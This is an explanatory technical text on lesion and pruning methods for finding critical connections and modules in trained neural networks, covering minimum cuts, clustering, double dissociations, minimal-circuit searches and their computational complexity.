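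In one study, researchers tracked two messages, the correct answer and an attribute that the output should not reveal, such as a person's sex. They cut each connection separately and measured the change in accuracy and in bias, meaning how much the output revealed about the attribute. The data were 10,000 artificial examples, 10,600 records from the 1994 US census labelled by income, and images of handwritten digits. They trained 100 networks for each combination of dataset and network size.

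The table gives the correlation between a connection's flow and the change after cutting it. A negative value means that cutting connections with more flow tended to cause a larger fall.

| Data | Hidden layers | First layer tested: accuracy / bias | Last layer: accuracy / bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 1 layer of 3 units | −0.35 / −0.47 | −0.20 / −0.03 |
| Census | 1 layer of 3 units | −0.77 / −0.52 | −0.11 / −0.18 |
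| Census | 2 layers of 3 units | −0.57 / −0.62 | −0.04 / −0.10 |
| Digits | 5 layers of 6 units | −0.12 / −0.04 | +0.03 / +0.12 |

Flow was a moderate to good guide in the early layers of the smallest networks and a poor one elsewhere. The researchers suggest that cuts in the last layer did little because two output units encoded the same answer, and that a single connection rarely matters much in a larger network. The flow score also includes the weight's size, which could account for part of the correlation.

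Flows were more useful for choosing several connections to weaken together. In the networks trained on artificial data, weakening the connections with the most bias flow relative to accuracy flow lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by only 2. On the census data, this method also gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than choosing connections at random.

Venkatesh and colleagues give two reasons why information flow and the effect of a cut can differ. A unit may hold a lot of information about M but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it changes nothing. Or a unit may carry no information about M but act as a gate that controls whether M gets through, so removing it changes how the output depends on M. Gates are common in recurrent networks that update a memory only at certain times. A recurrent connection can also carry information at one step and none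 at the next, while a lasting cut removes the connection at every step. Any score for the connection would have to combine the flows at different steps.

### Signals that return through the surroundings

When a network controls an agent, a signal can leave the network and come back. Déletang and colleagues write the loop as

$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega), \quad o_t = O(w_t, \omega), \quad m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega), \quad a_t = A(m_t, \omega)$$

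where $w$ is the state of the world, $o$ the observation, $m$ the agent's memory, $a$ its action and $\omega$ the random seed. (Here $M$ is the function that updates the memory.) Even if someone cuts every recurrent connection, so that $m_t$ no longer depends directly on $m_{t-1}$, the old memory can still affect the new one through the action, the world and the next observation.

Their experiment used another T-shaped maze, in which a grass or sand tile at the start showed which end held the reward. The agents could see only one tile in each direction, so the cue was soon out of sight. One agent had a recurrent memory and the other had none, yet both chose the correct end with a probability of at least 0.977. The experimenters suspected that the agent without memory was using the nearest wall of the wide corridor to keep track of the cue, so they pushed both agents to the opposite wall.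 The recurrent agent still chose correctly with a probability of 0.996, but the other agent's probability fell to 0.107 after a grass cue and 0.004 after a sand cue.

Agents can come to rely on their surroundings without being rewarded for it. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, responding only to their current view. When the experimenters drew a visible shortest path on the grid, agents with 16 weights per action earned more reward than agents with 64 weights did without the path. But the drawn path did not record anything the agent had done. In a more relevant test, each agent left a trail that gradually faded. The trail let agents with 256 weights per action match or beat larger agents without one, but the evidence at other sizes was weaker or absent.

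An agent that stores a cue in its position or its trail could keep performing well after a cut to its recurrent connections. An ordinary separation test would show that the cue still affects its choice, so the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the cut had missed a connection.

The experimenter can test the network alone by recording the observations from one trial and replaying them in both runs, changing only the cue. The later observations are then the same whatever the agent does, so any remaining difference between the runs must have travelled inside the network. For the agent without memory, the difference disappears as soon as the cue is out of sight. If the cue affects the choice in a live run but not in a replay, the signal is passing through the surroundings.

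During replay, the observations may stop matching the agent's actions. An agent that moves towards the left wall might see the view from the right. This mismatch never happened in training and could disrupt the network for unrelated reasons. Repeating the test with a recording from each cue condition helps to reveal such disruption, because each cue is then tested at least once with a recording from its own kind of trial.

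## Do groups of units found in a network do separate jobs?

An experimenter must specify a source and a target to compute a minimum cut. Other methods don't require either and divide the whole network into groups of units. Researchers then silence or disconnect each group to test whether it does a separate job.

### Two ways to divide a network

The normalised cut favours groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. For groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ it is

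$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{w(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $w(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the connections between group $X_i$ and the rest of the network. To get $\text{vol}(X_i)$, we add up the weights attached to each unit in the group. The calculation uses the size of each weight and ignores its sign and direction. A lower value means a cleaner division.

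Modularity maximisation compares the links inside groups with what chance would produce. It looks for the division with the highest value of

$$Q=\sum_{ij}\big(A_{ij}-P_{ij}\big)\,\delta(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between units $i$ and $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the strength expected by chance. The last factor is 1 if the two units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. A common choice for $P_{ij}$ is the product of the two units' total link strengths, divided by the sum of these totals over all units.

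In an example network of seven units, a, b and c are joined to one another with weight 4, and so are d, e and f. A link of weight 2 joins c to d, and a link of weight 1 joins g to f.

| Division | Weight severed | Normalised cut | Q | A minimum cut between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c / d, e, f, g | 2 | 2/26 + 2/28 = 0.15 | 23.0 | a and f |
| g / all others | 1 | 1/1 + 1/53 = 1.02 | −0.04 | a and g |
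| a / all others | 8 | 8/8 + 8/46 = 1.17 | −2.4 | a and b |

The minimum cut depends on the chosen source and target, and it can split a tightly connected group or remove a single unit. The other two methods pick the first division regardless of which units carry the input and output. They penalise tiny groups, so they avoid the trivial cuts that a minimum cut tends to give in a dense network. But they don't account for the route from cue to response, so cutting the connections across a boundary they find may not block any signal that the behaviour depends on.

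Checking every possible division of a large network takes too long, so researchers use approximate methods for both the normalised cut and modularity. They also have to choose the number of groups for the normalised cut, whereas maximising modularity determines the number.

### What a double dissociation supports

If lesioning group A harms task 1 and spares task 2, task 1 might just be more fragile and fail first under any damage. Neuropsychologists therefore also look for a group B whose lesioning harms task 2 and spares task 1. The two results together are called a double dissociation. A difference in fragility can't explain both, so each task must depend on something the other doesn't need.

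The two tasks may still share most of their units and connections. For example, a network could receive two noisy signals and report which is larger on average. One linear unit keeps a running total, $d$, of the first signal minus the second. It sends $d$ to a ReLU unit p and $-d$ to a ReLU unit q, so p is active when the first signal is ahead and q when the second is. The output is p minus q. A positive output means "first", a negative one means "second", and zero counts as no answer.

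If we cut the connection from p to the output, the network fails every trial on which the first signal is larger and gets all the others right. If we cut the connection from q instead, the reverse happens. This is a perfect double dissociation between two types of trial, but both types depend on the same unit, which keeps a running total. Cutting that unit's self-connection would impair performance on both, so lesions at several points along the route to the output can reveal a shared mechanism that lesions near the output do not.

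### Clusters in image networks

The first lesion tests of groups found by normalised cuts used feed-forward networks. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* reports tests on image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units, after pruning had removed 90% of the weights. The researchers divided each network into four groups, then compared its normalised cut with those of 320 copies with the weights shuffled within each layer. All ten networks trained on small pictures of clothing had a lower normalised cut than every shuffled copy. Only one of ten trained on photographs did, but nine did when training included dropout, which silences random units at each training step.

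These differences were reliable but not large. Suppose we pick a group at random, then pick one of its connections with probability proportional to its weight. The probability that this connection leads out of the group is the normalised cut divided by the number of groups. It was 43% for the clothing networks trained with dropout, compared with 50% for their shuffled copies. The results also depended on using four groups. With two groups, none of the 40 networks trained on clothing or handwritten digits was significantly more clustered than its shuffled copies, while 18 of the 20 photograph networks were.

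The researchers divided the units of one clothing network into ten groups and split these by layer into 24 pieces. They disconnected each piece from its inputs and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from disconnecting 100 random sets of the same number of units in the same layer. Nine pieces met their standard for importance, which required a piece to contain at least 5% of its layer's units, lower accuracy by more than one percentage point when disconnected, and do more harm than every random set. Disconnecting the most harmful piece lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, while disconnecting random sets of that size lowered it by 0.4 on average.

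The clusters contained units that mattered, but they were not independent. Lesioning two pieces from different clusters lowered performance by 5.5 and 3.5 points when done separately, but by about 20 points when done together.

A fall in overall accuracy is also weak evidence of what a cluster does. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how unevenly each lesion affected different classes of image. Lesioning a cluster that recognises dogs, for example, should reduce accuracy on dogs much more than on cars. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, using the score $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the cluster's result and $\mu$ is the average for the random groups. A score of 1 means no difference, and 1.2 means the cluster's result was 1.5 times the random average.

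The table gives average scores for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. VGG and ResNet are standard designs for image recognition.

| Network and images | Fall in accuracy | Unevenness across classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, small photographs | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 1.21 | 0.79 |
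| ResNet18, large photographs | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The typical cluster mattered more than a random group in two networks and less in the other three. Even so, clusters that were unusually harmful to lesion were more common than chance would predict, so the method can find a few important groups among many ordinary ones. But in all five networks, lesioning a cluster affected the classes more evenly than lesioning a random group did, which is evidence against each cluster handling particular classes.

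A cluster could still have a different kind of job, such as detecting a texture that appears in many classes. Hod and colleagues generated images to excite a whole cluster at once, and in most of the networks these images excited the clusters more strongly than similar images excited random groups. The difference was largest in a network where they had clustered units by correlated activity. The clustering method partly explains this, because units that respond to the same images are easier to excite together.

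### Two modules on one line

*Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to the running-total example. They trained recurrent networks of 100 units to report which of two noisy stimuli had the higher mean. They then applied modularity maximisation to the correlations between units' activity, so units whose activity rose and fell together usually landed in the same module. Because the modules are based on correlations rather than weights, the experimenter still has to decide which weights to cut.

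In one network, the method found four modules. Module 1's activity rose as the evidence favoured stimulus 1, and module 2's rose as it favoured stimulus 2. When Tanner and colleagues cut the connections from module 1 to the output units, accuracy fell to nearly 0% on trials where stimulus 1 was correct and did not change on the others. Cutting module 2's output connections instead reduced accuracy only on trials where stimulus 2 was correct.

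Guessing would have given about 50% accuracy, so an accuracy near zero means the damaged network consistently chose the wrong stimulus. We would expect this if the output compares two opposing signals and one is missing. The cuts show that the output uses both modules. Because the recurrent connections stayed intact, we can't tell from these cuts whether the modules accumulate evidence separately.

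In a further experiment, Tanner and colleagues did cut recurrent connections, in 100 trained networks. This time they grouped the units by their input weights. They removed the positive connections within one group, from largest to smallest, while giving the network a strong, steady input for one of the stimuli. Removing connections within the first group left the network's state closer to the boundary between the two decisions when the input favoured stimulus 1. When the input favoured stimulus 2, it had little effect and sometimes pushed the state further from the boundary. Removing connections within the second group had the reverse effect.

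This result is stronger because it concerns the recurrent computation itself and held on average across many networks. But these networks store evidence on a line attractor, a row of states in which the network can rest. The network's position along the row records the running difference between the stimuli, and the decision changes near the middle. The two groups support opposite ends of this row. They are separate in that damaging either end does little damage to the other, but together they store one quantity.

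Tanner and colleagues also lesioned every unit in turn and measured how the network's movement from state to state changed. Units with correlated activity tended to have similar lesion effects. The correlation between similarity in activity and similarity in lesion effects was 0.59 in a network that had to remember a "go" or "no-go" signal, but only 0.26 in one that compared stimuli. In the second network, similarity in activity therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in how similar two units' lesion effects were.

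### Networks that learn many tasks

Separate jobs are easier to recognise in a network that performs several tasks. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks at once and found that the recurrent units formed clusters. When they silenced one cluster, the network did worse on the tasks that involved a particular computation but still performed well on the rest.

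Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 tasks and measured how much each unit's activity varied between stimuli in each period of each task. They grouped units that varied in the same periods into clusters. Silencing one cluster harmed only tasks in which the network had to wait before responding. In two of these tasks, silencing it greatly changed the network's resting states during the response period but not while the stimulus was present. Silencing another cluster, which was active in tasks that required a response in the direction opposite to the stimulus, barely changed the resting states in tasks that required a response towards the stimulus.

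On this account, clusters do separate jobs, but each job is only part of a task, such as holding a direction in memory or turning that memory into a response. Driscoll and colleagues use the word "motifs" for the reusable patterns of dynamics that carry out these jobs. Networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs between related tasks, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

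Whether a motif belongs to a distinct group of units depends on the activation function. Clusters of units were clear in networks whose units could only have positive activity. In networks that used tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, Driscoll and colleagues found similar relationships between tasks but no matching groups of units. For example, suppose a network stores two unrelated numbers, $a$ and $b$. If unit 1 holds $a$ and unit 2 holds $b$, silencing unit 1 destroys only $a$. If unit 1 holds $a+b$ and unit 2 holds $a-b$, the network stores the same information, but silencing either unit damages both numbers. A ReLU unit cannot hold $a-b$ when $b$ is larger than $a$, because its activity cannot be negative. This constraint favours keeping the numbers in different units.

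Lesions of clusters therefore can't rule out separate computations. They can show only whether the computations are in separate units.

Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023), in *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, found less clear-cut results in networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, as neurons do. They trained a network of 256 units on 12 tasks and clustered the units by firing rate. They then tested each cluster, first by cutting all its outgoing connections and then by keeping only that cluster. Some tasks depended heavily on one cluster. For example, a task that required the network to reproduce a stimulus after a delay relied especially on cluster 13. In a simpler version without the delay, cutting the outgoing connections of different clusters did similar amounts of harm.

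Losing cluster 1 did the most damage in all but one of the tasks, and the cluster also performed better alone than the others did. Pugavko and colleagues attribute this to units that respond in many tasks. The cluster's size may matter too, since such units formed the larger of the network's two main groups. Testing random sets of the same number of units would help separate the two explanations.

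The clearest double dissociation between tasks comes from Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*. They trained 20 networks on five tasks that required choosing the most valuable offer. In four tasks the offers appeared together, and one of these had three offers instead of two. In the fifth, two offers appeared one after the other, so the network had to remember the first.

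Battista and colleagues grouped the units by how much their activity varied in each task. One cluster served all five tasks, another mainly the three-offer task and a third the task with successive offers.

| Cluster silenced | Three-offer task | Successive-offer task | Other three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-offer cluster | Impaired | Largely spared | Largely spared |
| Successive-offer cluster | Largely spared | Impaired | Largely spared |
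| Shared cluster | Severely impaired | Severely impaired | Severely impaired |

The two specialised clusters pass the test for a double dissociation, but neither can do its task without the shared cluster, as the third row shows. They seem to add a memory or a third option to a common mechanism for choosing. Battista and colleagues also set all the recurrent weights to zero. The networks could no longer choose, but their activity still carried information about each offer's value, which suggests that the input connections compute the values and the recurrent connections compare them.

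Part of this result is unsurprising because of how the researchers chose the clusters. A cluster whose activity hardly varies during a task carries little information about the offers in that task, so removing it is likely to do little harm. The finding that each specialised cluster was needed for its own task is informative, because a unit's activity can vary during a task without contributing to it.

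### Are the boundaries in the network or in the method?

A clustering method will return groups even when units differ only gradually. The number of groups can depend on a setting, as it did for the image networks, and Driscoll and colleagues call their threshold for separating clusters arbitrary. For some lesions they combined neighbouring clusters.

The module a unit belongs to can also change with the task. When Tanner and colleagues trained one network on two tasks, its units grouped so differently in each that the task could be identified from the grouping alone.

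The main alternative to modules is to describe activity with continuous patterns, in which every unit takes part to some degree. Principal component analysis finds the patterns that account for most of the variation. In the networks that Tanner and colleagues studied, the average activity of the modules correlated strongly with the main patterns (0.89 for the comparison task and 0.95 for the go/no-go task). Both descriptions therefore fit the recordings about equally well. Tanner and colleagues prefer modules partly because an experimenter can remove one module and leave the others, whereas removing a pattern affects every unit. This makes modules convenient for lesion experiments, but it is not evidence that the network has sharp boundaries.

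A network can also reuse a computation without sharp boundaries between groups of units. Osako and colleagues found that one pattern of activity in the frontal cortex of mice held a stimulus in memory during a first delay and the coming response during a second. The more the mice shared this pattern between the two delays, the better they performed. A pattern can do a distinct job in this way while its units also take part in other patterns.

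The evidence for real modules is strongest in the multitask networks, because lesions had selective effects that recordings alone could not establish. It is weaker in networks trained on one task, where the modules may be two parts of one computation. Tanner and colleagues use the economist Herbert Simon's term "nearly decomposable", meaning that the parts of a system work mostly, but not entirely, independently.

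An experimenter could test whether the boundary between two groups of 40 units is real by lesioning sets of 40 that contain 40, 30, 20, 10 and no units from the first group, with the rest from the second. The sets should include units near the boundary as well as far from it. If the boundary is real, lesioning units just inside the first group should have much the same effect as lesioning units deep within it, and quite a different effect from lesioning units just across the boundary. If the units instead differ continuously, the effects should change gradually from one side to the other.

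Another test is to cut all the connections between the groups and leave those within each group intact. If the groups work independently, each should keep doing its job, and this cut should do less harm than a matched random one. Groups found from activity could easily fail this test, since Tanner and colleagues found that similarity in recurrent weights was a poor guide to which units were active together. A failure would not prove that the groups share one job, because one group may need the other's result. In the economic-choice networks, for example, cutting the specialised clusters off from the shared one would probably impair both specialised tasks.

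## Which other searches find a small critical set?

A minimum cut selects connections by the paths that removing them would block, and a clustering method selects groups of units by their wiring or activity. An experimenter can also search directly for a small set of connections that the behaviour depends on. This can be the smallest set that sustains the behaviour on its own or the smallest set whose removal stops it, and the two sets can contain different connections.

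The table compares four searches. The costs are for a network of 512 units, which has 262,144 recurrent weights.

| Search | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| By weight size | Sort the weights, delete the smallest first and test the behaviour at each stage | One test per stage |
| Greedy deletion | Delete one connection, test the behaviour, restore the connection if the behaviour fails, and move to the next | 262,144 tests for one pass |
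| Gradient scoring | Estimate every connection's effect at once, keep the highest scorers and test them | Two forward runs and one backward run per pair of trials, plus one test per set size |
| Noise-guided pruning | Feed in noise, record how the units fluctuate together, delete connections at random with chances based on the recording, and strengthen the rest | One recording, plus one test per stage |

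### Deleting the smallest weights first

Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, measured how much damage small networks tolerate by deleting their weakest connections first. They trained ten networks, each with 50 units and 2,500 recurrent connections, to raise their output only if both inputs had received a pulse. The output had deteriorated for every combination of inputs by the time the weakest 14% of connections were deleted, and the networks had stopped working by 20%. Deleting only positive or only negative weights also disrupted them.

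The 24 networks that Senthil and Chaudhuri pruned tolerated much more pruning, staying well above chance after losing the weakest 60% of their connections. The two studies used different tasks and measures of success, so the reason for the difference is unclear. In both, though, weak connections mattered once enough of them were removed. Ranking connections by weight size gives the same order for every behaviour, so it can't show which connections serve one behaviour and not another.

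### Deleting connections one at a time

Greedy deletion tests the behaviour directly but is slow. A connection that was essential early on may become removable after others have gone, so a thorough search repeats the pass until every remaining connection is essential. In the 512-unit network, this could take about 34 billion tests.

Group testing can be much faster when only a few parts matter. The experimenter deletes a large batch of parts and, if the behaviour survives, discards them all after a single test. If the behaviour fails, the experimenter splits the batch and tests the pieces.

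*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a simulated fly nerve cord of 4,604 neurons. The simulation came from *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025), which also reported a reduced circuit of 148 neurons that still produced a walking rhythm. Greedy deletion, testing 32 candidates at each step, could remove only about 12 neurons in 400 tests. Group testing reduced the network to 148 neurons in five of seven runs, using 66 to 97 tests. The other two runs stalled at 319 and 4,046 neurons with most of their tests unused.

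### Four kinds of minimality

A greedy search can also stop at a set much larger than necessary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a circuit of six components that read two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

- $v_1$ holds $x_2$.
- $v_2$ and $v_3$ both hold $x_1$.
- $v_4$ and $v_5$ both hold $x_1$ XOR $x_2$.
- $v_6$ holds $x_2$ XOR $x_2$, which is always 0.

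The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output always equals $x_2$. A set of components is sufficient if it alone gives $x_2$ for every input. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four ways a sufficient set can be minimal.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six: removing $v_1$ breaks the set, but $v_6$ can go |
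| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$: no single component can go, but $v_2$ and $v_3$ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it is sufficient | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient set has fewer components | $v_1$ |

Greedy deletion removes only $v_6$ from this circuit, whatever order it follows. It keeps five components when one would be enough, because deleting either member of a pair leaves the other uncancelled. Excitatory and inhibitory connections that cancel each other could cause the same problem in a recurrent network. Niels and Iván similarly point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can pass published tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality while containing a smaller circuit that also passes.

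Quasi-minimal sets are easy to find. If connections are restored one at a time in a fixed order, starting from none, the behaviour fails at first and works once all are restored, so at some point restoring a single connection makes it work. A binary search finds such a point in about 18 tests for 262,144 connections. But this identifies only one essential connection in the set, and most of the others may be superfluous.

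Greedy deletion gets stuck in the XOR circuit because adding a component can break a sufficient set, as adding $v_2$ to $v_1$ does. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if this can't happen. With a monotonic test, one greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal set. The search keeps a component only if removing it from the current set makes the test fail. Every subset of the remaining components must then fail too, because adding components can't make a sufficient set fail.

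They prove that a test is monotonic if it requires a set to match the full network for every input in a range, and for every value the removed components could take on inputs from a range at least as wide. The proof also assumes that activity values from different inputs can be combined freely. They use software that proves statements about networks to check whether a set meets the test's requirements, and tested the method on feed-forward image models.

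Even the requirement on inputs alone made a large difference. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, a greedy search that tested only sample inputs took a third of a second per set and kept about 13 neurons on average, but only 19% of its sets stayed accurate for all slightly altered inputs. When the search had to prove that accuracy, every set met the requirement, but the sets averaged 16 neurons and took about ten minutes each to find.

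### Blocking sets and graph cuts

A blocking set is a set of components whose removal makes every sufficient set fail. If the test is monotonic, a set is blocking exactly when removing it from the full network makes the behaviour fail, so "blocking" and "necessary" mean the same thing. If the test is not monotonic, the two can differ. Removing $v_2$ from the full XOR circuit breaks it, but $v_2$ is not a blocking set, because $v_1$ works without it.

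A behaviour can fail while a path from source to target remains, as the worked example in the section on minimum cuts showed. The size of the smallest blocking set depends on the output the behaviour requires. In that example, a cue of size 1 at s reaches t at step 3 by three routes, s→a→c→t, s→b→c→t and s→b→d→t, and each adds 1 to the output. All the weights are positive, so adding a connection can't lower the output, and a test that requires a minimum output is monotonic.

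| Output required at step 3 | Smallest blocking set | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 2 connections, such as s→a and s→b | 3 connections |
| At least 2 | 1 connection, either s→b or c→t | 5 connections |
| 3 | 1 connection, any of the seven on the routes | 7 connections |

A blocking set has to cut every route only if the behaviour just needs some signal to arrive. A graph cut can also fail to block a behaviour. For example, removing every path from a cue would not stop a rhythm the network generates by itself.

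Hadad and colleagues prove that, when the test is monotonic, blocking sets and sufficient sets determine each other through hitting sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. The smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a smallest sufficient set, and the same holds with "blocking" and "sufficient" swapped.

When the output has to be at least 2, cutting either s→b or c→t alone blocks the behaviour, so every sufficient set must contain both. The other minimal blocking sets are pairs, such as a→c with d→t. Adding b→c, b→d and d→t includes at least one connection from each pair, which gives a sufficient set of five connections.

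This result gives a way to search for the smallest sufficient set. The experimenter removes single components, then pairs, then triples, and records which removals break the behaviour. A standard solver then finds the smallest hitting set, which contains at least one component from each of these blocking sets. Any sufficient set must be at least this large, so if the hitting set is itself sufficient, no smaller one exists. Hadad and colleagues stopped at triples, which was enough to find the smallest set in some runs on small image models. A 512-unit recurrent network has about 34 billion pairs of connections, so an experimenter would first have to group the connections or rule most of them out.

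### Why the smallest set is hard to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard several of these searches are in multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple feed-forward networks. The sets they analysed contain neurons instead of connections.

| Search | For one given input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
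| At most $k$ neurons that are sufficient | NP-complete | Complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class thought to be harder |
| At most $k$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most $k$ neurons that overlap every sufficient set | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A quasi-minimal sufficient set of any size | Polynomial time | Open |

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of the problems in the first three rows. Adolfi and colleagues also show that approximation is hard. For example, no such algorithm can guarantee a set that is larger than the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons. By contrast, a minimum cut can be found in polynomial time because the search uses only paths and capacities, without predicting the network's output.

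The results should also apply to recurrent networks in general, because a recurrent network can run any feed-forward one by using a separate group of units for each layer. The results describe the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are usually easier, since existing search methods often give inconsistent results. They suggest that methods which delete one component at a time find quasi-minimal sets, which can reproduce the behaviour on the tested inputs while containing many unnecessary parts.

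### Scoring every connection with gradients

Gradients can set the capacities for a minimum cut, and they can also rank connections. One common method runs the network on an ordinary input and on an altered one. It scores each connection by multiplying the change in the sending unit's activity by how sensitive the network's error is to the receiving unit. Scoring every connection takes two forward runs and one backward run in total. A more careful method averages the sensitivity over several inputs between the original and the altered one. Using 20 such inputs takes about 20 times as long.

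*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) applied these scores to graph neural networks, which update each point of a graph using information from its neighbours. The method takes the highest-scoring connection, adds the input-to-output path through it with the highest total score, then repeats this with the next connection. This avoids dead ends, but finding the path quickly requires a network without loops, so a recurrent network would have to be unrolled first.

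One of the networks calculated the shortest distance from a starting point to other points. The method recovered a 10-parameter circuit from the network's 18,240 connections. Earlier theory had predicted the same circuit.

| Active part of the network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.0578 |
| The 10-parameter circuit alone | 0.0545 |
| Everything except the circuit | 21,870.68 |

The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary. The exact size of the last figure means little, because the error measure divides the true distance by the predicted one and becomes very large when the prediction is close to zero.

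This was also an easy case, because training had penalised nonzero weights and ranking the connections by weight size found the same circuit. The penalty took time to shrink the set of connections the network relied on. The full network performed well on new graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, but the final circuit did so alone only after about 3,000.

He and colleagues trained another network to report both the distance to each point and whether the point was reachable. Eleven of its 18,432 connections gave 98% accuracy on reachability. With those eleven removed, the network called every point reachable, so its remaining 82% accuracy understates the damage.

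In a harder test, one network of 99,712 connections learned seven graph tasks and applied the same weights repeatedly, as a recurrent network does. For most tasks, scoring connections by gradient found better circuits than scoring them by weight size. The simplest score, the gradient with respect to the weight itself, often did best, even though it had failed to find the 10-parameter circuit. This is a reason to compare several scores by directly testing the set of connections each one selects.

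### Pruning guided by noise

Moore and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Using noise to probe recurrent neural network structure and prune synapses*, proposed a method that doesn't use a behaviour score. The experimenter feeds independent noise into every unit and records the activity. The connection to unit $i$ from unit $j$ then survives with probability

$$p_{ij}=\begin{cases}K\,w_{ij}\,(C_{ii}+C_{jj}-2C_{ij}) & \text{if } w_{ij}>0\\ K\,|w_{ij}|\,(C_{ii}+C_{jj}+2C_{ij}) & \text{if } w_{ij}<0\end{cases}$$

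Here $C_{ii}$ is the variance of unit $i$'s activity, $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of units $i$ and $j$, and $K$ controls how many connections survive. Probabilities above 1 are set to 1. The weight of each surviving connection becomes $w_{ij}/p_{ij}$.

For a positive connection, the expression in brackets is the variance of the difference between the two units' activities. If this variance is small, the activities rise and fall together. Other routes probably link the units, so the direct connection is likely to be redundant.

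Moore and Chaudhuri proved that for certain networks the method nearly preserves the eigenvalues, which determine how fast patterns of activity grow or fade. The number of connections needed grows in proportion to $N \log N$ for $N$ units, whereas a full network has about $N^2$. But the proof requires symmetric connections and activity that decays quickly, which trained recurrent networks rarely have.

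Senthil and Chaudhuri therefore tested the method on their 24 trained networks. The table shows the share of the original performance that remained, averaged over removal levels from 10% to 80% of the recurrent weights.

| Method | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Noise-guided, with a limit on strengthening | 89% |
| Noise-guided | 86% |
| Random deletion with chances based on weight size, then strengthening | 86% |
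| Estimating each deletion's effect on activity and adjusting the other weights | 80% |
| Lowest noise scores deleted first, no strengthening | 75% |
| Smallest weights deleted first, no strengthening | 69% |
| Noise-guided, with the probabilities shuffled among connections | 34% |
| Random deletion, no strengthening | 9% |

Strengthening the surviving connections matters because connections that are individually redundant can be important together. Suppose ten connections of weight 0.1 carry the same signal, supplying 1 in total. If each survives with probability 0.2, two survive on average. Dividing their weights by 0.2 raises each to 0.5, which restores the total of 1. Without strengthening, the two would supply only 0.2. Deleting the lowest-scoring connections first might remove all ten.

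Each connection needs its own amount of strengthening. When Senthil and Chaudhuri instead scaled the surviving connections to restore each unit's total incoming weight, the networks kept only 35% of their performance. Too much strengthening also does harm, because very strong connections can make a recurrent network unstable. With 70% of connections removed, the typical survivor's strength was multiplied by 2.3, but the largest multiplier in each network averaged 872. Capping the multiplier at 3.7 gave the best result in the table.

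Noise-guided pruning shows that a network can keep working with far fewer connections, but the remaining connections are not necessarily the ones the trained network depended on. Another random draw would keep different members of a redundant group, and the method also strengthens the remaining connections, which lets them replace the deleted ones. To find out whether the original network needs these connections, an experimenter would have to restore all the original weights and then cut only those connections.

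### Enough to keep or fatal to lose

A sufficient set can depend on parts that the full network may not need, as in the fly-walking model. However, that model's connections come from anatomy instead of training, and the experimenters removed whole neurons. Pugliese and colleagues published a reduced circuit containing the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, numbered 277, 617 and 1167. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this circuit and several variants on 32 new settings of the model's parameters.

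| Interneurons kept | Settings with a walking rhythm | Average loss in rhythm score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 32 | 0.912 |
| 277, 617 and 1167 | 32 of 32 | 0.017 |
| 277 and 617 | 0 of 32 | 0.912 |
| 277, 617 and 86 | 31 of 32 | 0.078 |
| 277, 617, 1167 and 86 | 32 of 32 | 0.0004 |

The first row is an essential check because the search always protected the stimulated and motor neurons from deletion. In a different model, which had 2,488 neurons, the protected neurons alone reproduced 95% of the normal response. The search could then delete everything else, which showed only that the protected neurons were already enough.

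Removing neuron 1167 from the reduced circuit is as harmful as removing all three interneurons. Neuron 86 can largely replace it, and the full model contains both, but the reduction removed neuron 86. This is partly why neuron 1167 looks indispensable in the reduced circuit. Any search that deletes parts until no more can be removed may create this kind of dependence.

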